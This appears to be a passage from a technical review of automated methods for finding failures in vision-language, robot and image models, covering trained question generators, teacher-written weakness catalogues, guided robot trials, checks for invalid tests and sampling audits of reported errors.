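Training then makes questions with above-average rewards more likely. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of removing the rewards for variety. The questioner and the target model were both copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the pictures were 1,000 everyday photographs. In this table, a skill is an ability that a question requires, such as reading a sign.

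| Reward for a valid failure | Target model's failure rate | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every failure | 66.7% | 108 |
| Higher if the question is new for the picture | 56.5% | 118 |
| Higher for new questions and for rare openings | 47.6% | 126 |

The questioner that caused the most failures did so by repeating a few kinds of question. The workers in the 2011 game by Attenberg and colleagues had similarly sought easy errors. A search that aims only for a high failure rate tends to find the same error many times.

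With the full reward, the questioner still outperformed the methods that didn't use reinforcement learning. The target model failed 32.2% of the untrained questioner's valid questions and 39.9% of those from the best of the other methods. Gemini 3 Flash, an independent model that made the final judgements, agreed with human raters on only 75% of verdicts about answers, though Jain and colleagues report that the human ratings confirm the gain.

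A stronger target model needs a stronger questioner. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B failed 29.4% of the questions when Jain and colleagues used a questioner with three billion parameters, and 39.0% when they used one with seven billion. A company that regularly tests new versions would therefore have to upgrade its questioner from time to time and probably retrain it for each version, which takes computing time but little human time.

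Software forms groups by listing the skills each question requires, then clustering and labelling them. The results could help a team decide which old errors to keep testing. With the smaller questioner, target models of three sizes each failed about half of the questions about recognising logos. On questions about spotting small differences, the failure rate fell from 58% for the smallest model to 12% for the largest. However, "logo recognition" is much broader than a description such as "bananas on a kitchen counter". The rates also come from questions that the questioner had learned to make difficult, so they don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary questions about logos.

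### A catalogue that a stronger model rewrites

The search that Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, describe keeps its findings in words, much like AdaTest's tree of groups. They were developing a vision-language model small enough to run on a phone. A model about 60 times as large, Qwen3.6-27B, acted as its teacher and looked for its weaknesses. In each round of the search:

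1. The software picks 21 pictures from 52 public datasets. It reserves some of the choice for exploring all of them and otherwise favours datasets on which the small model has often failed.
2. The teacher reads a catalogue of known weaknesses and writes up to four questions per picture to test them, along with the expected answers.
3. The small model answers.
4. The teacher looks at the picture again and grades the answers.
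5. The teacher receives the catalogue and the 40 latest failures, and rewrites the catalogue. It can merge, reword and rank entries or add new ones.

The developers wrote the first 13 entries themselves. They analysed the small model's errors by type of question, compared them with those of similar models, and read many of the failed answers. The search then ran for 300 rounds and 18,148 questions. The teacher graded 17,811 of the answers and marked 78.3% as wrong or partly wrong.

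By the end, the teacher had rewritten all 13 human entries and added 24 of its own. The human entry on numbers, for instance, listed misread prices, times and codes. The teacher added that the model omits percent signs, reads "S\$6" as "56" and "35%" as "39", and gets postcodes in footers wrong. Such details help someone writing training data.

The teacher rewrote every entry, but this is less impressive because its instructions asked for a rewritten catalogue after each round, and most of the human ideas survived. The teacher raised the severity of two entries and lowered none. It effectively dropped the entry on geometry and multi-step maths. Hashmi and colleagues say the evidence did not support that entry, but the teacher never wrote questions aimed at that weakness, so the search provides little evidence for or against it.

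Hashmi and colleagues also say that the loop went beyond human expectations, because eight of the 24 new entries fall into seven categories that no human entry covered, among them invented content, refusals and counting errors. Three of the seven had appeared within human entries, though not as categories. The teacher also had to sort failures under a fixed list of 19 labels, and its grading instructions already mentioned refusals and oddities such as garbled characters. The loop therefore showed that the small model had these problems, but the categories were not new. The other 16 entries are better evidence for the method. They describe new kinds of error within categories already covered by human entries, such as misreading stem-and-leaf plots, picking the wrong segment of a stacked chart, and confusing a table's header with its data. A person would probably have had to read thousands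 of answers to notice all of them.

The teacher added all 24 entries within the first 51 rounds. It had added no more by round 229, after another 10,872 graded questions. If the search had found everything it could in these datasets, a similar diagnosis of a later version of the model would need at most about 4,300 questions. But the fixed labels and the limit of 40 recent failures may also have made new entries less likely.

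The catalogue was useful in any case. Training data aimed at the diagnosed failures improved the small model more than the same amount of general data did in all four areas the developers measured.

### Choosing expensive trials for robots and vehicles

Each extra trial with a real robot takes time, can damage equipment, and usually requires someone to put everything back in place afterwards, whereas asking a language model another question costs a few cents. Software can save human time in robot testing by predicting which trials will fail and running those first.

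Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tried this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. They used a simulator and a single task, picking up one of seven objects such as an apple or a sponge. Each test is a scene defined by the object, its position and its orientation. At first, the software generates several random scenes at a time and runs the one that differs most from all earlier scenes. Once the trials include both successes and failures, the software trains a small classifier to predict the outcome from the scene's description, and retrains it after every trial.

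Kanwal and colleagues tested two ways of using the predictions. One sorts the new scenes by how different they are from earlier ones and runs the first that the classifier expects to fail. The other gives each scene a score,

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,p_{\text{fail}} + (1 - \alpha)\,d$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ is the distance from the closest earlier scene, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the trials already used, up to a limit of 0.85. Suppose that one scene has a predicted failure probability of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.9. After a quarter of the trials, the scores are 0.35 and 0.75, so the software tries the unfamiliar scene. After three quarters, they are 0.65 and 0.45, and it runs the likely failure.

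The table shows average failure rates over ten runs of 200 trials.

| Robot model | Random scenes | Most different scenes | Best method with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

For GR00T, collecting 100 failures would take about 280 random trials or 150 guided ones at these rates. Choosing varied scenes without predictions hardly helped. The failures from the guided search covered at least as much of the table as those from random scenes, so the search wasn't just repeating one failure. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so there was no need to search.

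Kanwal and colleagues say GR00T's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the robot model was the same and only the scenes were harder. The random trials give a better estimate of how often GR00T fails in this simulator.

The simulator checks whether the robot has grasped and lifted the object in each trial. This is a much more dependable oracle than a language model, but it exists only because the task is so simple. People chose the task, the seven objects and the area in which they could appear, so the search is limited to what they specified, as PromptAttack's is.

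A simulator can also misrepresent the real world. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a proxy system, which takes fewer resources to test, to decide which tests to run on the target system. Their software learns from the target tests already run how much to trust the proxy in each region of the scenario space, so it doesn't assume that a failure in the proxy will also occur in the target.

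To estimate the risk of a scenario, the software looks at similar ones. A model trained on the expensive tests predicts the target's risk for some of these neighbours, and the proxy provides measurements for the same neighbours and for some additional ones. The estimate is

$$\mu = \bar{y}_{\text{target}} + \beta\,(\bar{y}_{\text{extra}} - \bar{y}_{\text{proxy}})$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{target}}$ is the average predicted risk, $\bar{y}_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's average for the same neighbours, and $\bar{y}_{\text{extra}}$ is the proxy's average for the additional neighbours. The factor $\beta$ depends on how closely the predictions and the proxy's measurements vary together. If the three averages are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40 and $\beta$ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.58. If the proxy provides no information about the target in this region, $\beta$ is 0 and the estimate stays at 0.50.

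In each round, the software first selects scenarios that differ from those it has tested or that fall between known clusters. It keeps the ones whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold the user has set. Finally, it groups these into as many clusters as there are tests in the batch and runs the most central scenario from each.

Parashar and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In one, a four-legged robot had to walk at a requested speed, and a simulation was the proxy for the real robot. In another, a synthetic copy of a driving dataset was the proxy for the real images. The other two tasks were planning a car's movements and a robot arm's, and the proxy was a simulation that needed less computation than the target simulation or differed from it in other ways. With the same number of target tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as the strongest alternative, including severe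 ones that the alternatives missed. That figure comes from the best of four quite different tasks, so a user should expect a smaller gain on average.

A proxy can also be slow to run. One simulated walk took about two seconds, which allowed 2,000 proxy tests, but one run of the robot arm took 83 seconds, so the researchers ran only 110.

### How much work people still did

| | ProbeLLM | Trained questioner | VisionPsy-Nano | FATE-VLA | Proxy-guided search |
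|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses where to look | Selection rule, starting from a benchmark | Questioner, within a set of pictures | Teacher, starting from human entries | Classifier, within limits set by people | Risk estimate and coverage rule |
| Produces inputs | Language model | Questioner | Teacher writes questions about existing pictures | Software arranges scenes | Software picks from existing scenarios |
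| Judges outputs | Language model with a reference answer | Larger model looking at the picture | Teacher | Simulator | Safety measurement and human threshold |
| Names groups | Language model | Language models, by skill | Teacher | Nobody | Nobody |
| Compared with | Benchmarks and two automatic methods | Other ways of prompting or training the questioner | Human entries from before the search | Random and varied scenes | Random and other adaptive methods |

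None of the five studies reports how many hours people spent on preparation. For VisionPsy-Nano, people analysed errors and read outputs before the search began. For ProbeLLM, they only had to choose benchmarks and settings, although other people had already spent a great deal of time writing those benchmarks. The two robot methods do not name groups of failures, so a developer would still have to look through the failed scenes and work out what they have in common.

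Software might shorten the search by several hours per model. ProbeLLM's 500 questions produced between 185 and 400 failures per target model, at less than 10 cents per question. Users of AdaTest++ saved about 0.8 failures per minute, and at that rate a person would need roughly four to eight hours to find as many. The comparison is rough because those users were testing different models, and they had read each failure and confirmed it themselves.

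No study had people search the same target model for as long as the software did. The closest comparison, which uses the 13 human entries for VisionPsy-Nano, is between what people expected before the search and what software had found after 18,148 questions. People who had seen the same answers would have revised their entries too.

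## Checking the errors that an automatic search reports

An AdaTest user reads every failure before saving it. When software runs the whole search, it can report several hundred failures that nobody has read, and some of them will be false. A team needs people to check a sample of these failures to find out how far to trust the list.

A team that runs the same automatic search on every new version of a model should expect a growing share of the reported failures to be false as the model improves. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 generated tests have a wrong expected answer, close to the share that people found in ProbeLLM's sample, and that any model tested is marked as failing all 60. A weak model that also fails half of the 940 valid tests produces 530 reported failures, of which 11% are false. On the same tests, a strong model that fails 5% of the valid ones produces 107 reported failures, of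 which 56% are false.

### When the test is invalid

PromptAttack uses a median score, so a few pictures without the requested minivan have little effect, but it can report a false error when most of the pictures for a prompt lack one. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that only an oracle such as a person can reliably identify these false errors, although adjusting the prompts was enough to prevent them in their own experiments. A second classifier can do part of the checking with little effort. If it recognises a minivan, the picture probably contains one, but if both classifiers fail, either the minivan is missing or both are wrong.

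Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had people judge the output of five programs that alter pictures until a classifier gets them wrong. They call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. It doesn't have to look realistic, since a strangely coloured dog is still recognisable as a dog. But a valid picture may no longer match its original label. For example, if a program alters a 5 until the classifier outputs "6", the picture may now show a 6.

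Two people looked at each of the 220 pictures and said what it showed. The table gives averages across the programs and leaves out pictures on which the two people disagreed.

| Original picture | Still recognisable as something in the task | Of these, still showing the original object or digit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 5 | 96% | 79% |
| House number 5 | 81% | 38% |
| Pizza | 88% | 93% |

The programs differed widely, which the averages do not show. Sinvad, for example, produced 100 pictures of house numbers that the classifier apparently got wrong. The two judges agreed about 74 of these and recognised a digit in 67, but only about six still showed a 5. A developer checking these 74 would have found about one real error for every 12 pictures.

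Newer image generators have the same problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models* tested three kinds, including a version of Stable Diffusion, with 364 human judges.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) covers 1,819 reported failures. Only 634 of them (35%) were real, meaning that the picture was recognisable and still showed the original object. When Stable Diffusion generated the pictures, 128 of 144 failures on pizzas were real. On house numbers, 15 of 66 failures were real when it made small changes to the pictures, and only 4 of 95 when it made larger ones.

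The search itself contributes to false reports because it favours changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the expected answer, and removing the expected object does this effectively. The number of real failures can therefore fall even when the search reports more of them.

A team can make the generator draw more typical pictures, as Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did. Their generator turns a list of numbers $w$ into a picture, and they moved this list towards the average list $\bar{w}$:

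$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical pictures. For handwritten digits, two judges accepted 11 of 25 failures at $\psi = 1$ and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$. But the pictures accepted at $\psi = 0.6$ were about a fifth less varied on a standard measure, and a search for rare errors needs to keep most of that variety.

Invalid tests are also common in text. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes about 560,000 tests similar to CheckList's invariance and directional tests. Software changed an input, for example by paraphrasing it, and checked whether the target model's answer stayed the same or changed as expected. The three target models failed 18% of the tests on average. But one of them, Hermes 2, also did the more complicated rewriting for the tests, and if a paraphrase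 changes the meaning of a sentence, the answer may rightly change too. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that people checked 937 of the failures and found about 62% of them real. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the task and the type of change (*LLMORPH*, 2026), so another team can't assume that 62% of its own failures are real.

### Letting software reject invalid tests

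Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs that reject invalid pictures automatically. Both learn to compress and reconstruct the target model's training pictures, and reject any picture that they reconstruct badly. Their decisions matched people's 78% of the time on average, but sometimes they did much worse. In one set of handwritten digits, one program rejected 65 of the 75 pictures that people recognised, and it accepted all 18 that people didn't. These programs measure how closely a picture resembles the training data, but a search for unusual failures needs pictures that don't resemble it closely.

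It seems safer to let software decide the clear cases and ask people about the rest. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, tried this with a company whose software looks for defects in power equipment. To prepare for customers in Canada, the company had used an image generator to add rain, fog and snow to photographs from South Korea. People judged only 54.2% of 6,493 altered pictures valid. Some were missing parts of the equipment, and a picture of a cracked insulator was a valid test only if the insulator was still cracked after the change.

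The method trains a simple classifier on 13 measures of how an altered picture differs from its original. It accepts the labels that the classifier assigns with high confidence, asks a person to label a random batch of the remaining pictures, and retrains the classifier on the person's labels. It repeats these steps until every picture has a label.

| Pictures | Human labels needed for 96% correct verdicts | For 99% |
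|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| Small photographs of cars and other objects | 48.8% | 82.1% |

For the power equipment, 19.5% is about 1,270 labels. These results are the best from 720 combinations of settings, which the researchers could compare only because they already had all the labels. A company that starts without labels would probably need more labels than the researchers did.

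### Rebuilding car interiors in a real car

Even a picture that people accept may differ from what a camera would record. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, checked for this by rebuilding scenes with real people in a real car. Their tool, ISU-Test, tests models that look at a picture of a car's interior and report, for example, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Its search works like this:

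1. The software picks random values for 19 features, such as the driver's build, the lighting, and the position of a phone or suitcase.
2. A 3D program renders the scene. The software knows the right answers because it chose the contents.
3. The target model answers questions about 12 of the features.
4. The software scores the answers from 0 to 1. A mistake about the seat belt or a child costs 0.10, and one about a cola can costs 0.05.
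5. It keeps scenes with low scores and scenes that differ from earlier ones, then combines and alters them to make new scenes.

The table compares the failure rates of this search with those of random scenes. A score of 0.8 or lower requires at least two mistakes.

| Target model | Any mistake: random | Any mistake: ISU-Test | Score of 0.8 or lower: random | Score of 0.8 or lower: ISU-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
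| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7% | 88.2% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 60.0% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| BMW prototype | 37.2% | 66.5% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Lighter BMW prototype | 30.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

Sorokin and Friedl report that the search produced failure rates up to ten times as high as random scenes did, with the highest figure coming from Gemini at the 0.8 threshold. When any mistake counts as a failure, the search roughly doubled the rate at best. It also found hardly any new kinds of failure, because the failures from random scenes already covered at least 95% of the clusters.

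In a second experiment, the models wrote captions, and the software compared each one with a caption filled in from a template. Under the strictest thresholds, every caption counted as a failure, presumably because no model words a caption exactly like the template. Sorokin and Friedl also show a low-scoring caption that they say omits the driver's gender and the seat belt. But the caption describes the driver as "buckled into the driver's seat", so they are wrong about the seat belt.

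For the real car, they randomly chose 53 scenes from passing and failing tests of the lighter BMW prototype. Three people of suitable height and weight played the drivers, and a doll played the baby. Rebuilding the scenes took up to six hours, or about seven minutes per scene. Three other people confirmed that every photograph matched its rendered scene. The prototype then processed both the photographs and the rendered scenes. For 89% of the features, it was either right on both or wrong on both.

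Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely carry over to the real world. The 89% doesn't establish this, because it includes all the features that the prototype got right both times. The relevant figure is

$$\text{share of failures that held} = \frac{\text{wrong in both}}{\text{wrong in both} + \text{wrong only in the rendering}}$$

and they don't report it. The 53 scenes with 12 features each give 636 comparisons, so the two versions disagreed on about 70. If the prototype had made 50 mistakes on the rendered scenes, all 50 could have recurred in the real car, or none of them, and the agreement rate would have been 89% either way.

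The prototype often misread rendered scenes with a suitcase behind the front seats or a black belt on a black shirt. Some of these mistakes may come from the rendering, and in others a person might also miss the object. Making the renderings look more like photographs raised agreement by 2.6 percentage points. More powerful image generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera, which would have made the expected answers wrong.

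### Errors that appear by chance

A search that runs many valid tests and reports the worst results will also report some bad luck. Suppose that a target model fails 5% of the time on every group, so that it has no systematic errors at all. The software tests 1,230 groups, as many as in PromptAttack's minivan search, with 16 inputs each. The probability that a group shows four or more failures is

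$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{16}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{16-k} \approx 0.0070$$

About nine of the 1,230 groups will therefore seem to have a failure rate of at least 25%.

This calculation applies to software that counts failures. PromptAttack instead ranks groups by their median score, and the median looks bad only if about half of the 16 pictures fail. If failures are independent, chance would produce such a group in fewer than one in a thousand searches of this size. However, ranking by the median misses groups that fail on a quarter of their pictures, which a developer may want to know about.

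The remedy is to retest the worst groups on fresh inputs. Suppose now that ten of the 1,230 groups are systematic errors with a failure rate of 30%. The software retests every group that had four or more failures and keeps those that fail at least eight of 50 new tests. On average, this gives:

| | Groups with a 5% failure rate | Groups with a 30% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at first | 1,220 | 10 |
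| Selected for the retest | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Kept after the retest | 0.03 | 7.5 |

Before the retest, more than half of the groups the software selects are false alarms. The retest removes nearly all of them with about 800 new tests, compared with 19,680 in the first round. The new failure rate has to exclude each group's first 16 results, because the software used those results to select the group. The retest can't recover the two or three groups with real errors that the software missed because the model happened to do well on them in the first round.

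Language models add another source of randomness because they may answer the same question differently each time. The system in the ISU-Test study gave consistent answers in just over 90% of repeated runs, but the search had no safeguard against inconsistent ones. For the comparison with the real car, Sorokin and Friedl ran every picture three times and used the most common answers. Doing the same for every reported failure would take computing time but no human time.

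### Descriptions that name the wrong cause

A model can fail again on fresh inputs from a group even though the group's description is wrong. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, people's descriptions of failing clusters often matched the pictures but not the cause of the errors. A team can test a description by using only its words to collect new inputs. Suppose the description is "trains in snow". If the model fails on three of 50 new pictures that fit it, about as often as on other trains, snow does not explain the errors.

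The team should not collect these pictures with a search like AdaVision's, because it favours pictures that resemble earlier failures. The new pictures could then share the real cause of those failures, even if nobody has identified it. For example, if the failures on trains in snow were really caused by blur, the search might return more blurred trains in snow, and the description "trains in snow" would seem correct.

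A description of an error may also leave out part of its cause. Metzen and colleagues checked for this with functional ANOVA, which divides the variation in a classifier's scores among single features and combinations of features. Colour and background together explained much of the variation for minivans mistaken for police vans, but little of it for minivans mistaken for snowplows, where explaining most of the variation required combinations of at least three features. "Orange minivans in the snow" would therefore have been an incomplete description of the snowplow error. The analysis uses tests that the software has already run and needs no human labels, but it can only identify features on the experts' list.

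People still have to check that the new inputs match the description. An image generator may draw a minivan from the side when the prompt asks for a rear view. If the classifier fails on that picture, the failure is real but belongs to a different group.

### A sampling audit

A team can combine these checks so that people see only a small part of the results:

1. Software retests the worst groups on fresh inputs and drops those that no longer stand out.
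2. It draws a random sample of 50 failures from the retest, without favouring the most serious ones.
3. Two people independently decide whether each input is valid and what the right answer is. They see the target model's output only afterwards, and never the software's verdict, which might influence them.
4. A failure counts as confirmed if both people find the input valid and the output wrong.
5. For each group that the team wants to repair, someone checks the description on new inputs.

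Suppose that the retest produced 1,000 failures and people confirm 40 of the 50 in the sample. The best estimate is that 80% of the failures are real. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, gives the range

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.8$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the range is 67% to 89%, or about 670 to 890 real failures. If each judgement takes a minute, the sample would take 100 minutes of human time, while judging all 1,000 reported failures would take more than 33 hours. Confirming 160 failures in a sample of 200 would narrow the range to 74% to 85%.

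The range applies to the whole list. The ten unconfirmed failures could all come from one group with a badly written prompt, so people should also check several failures from each group before anyone repairs that group. Even if they confirm five out of five, the true share of real failures in the group could be as low as 55%. Each new version of the target model also needs a new sample, because the share of false failures tends to rise as the model improves.

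People should also judge a random sample of the passes, because the software may have marked some failures as passes. Neither this sample nor the sample of reported failures can reveal errors that the search never reached, such as a detector's failures on snowy stop signs if no test showed one.
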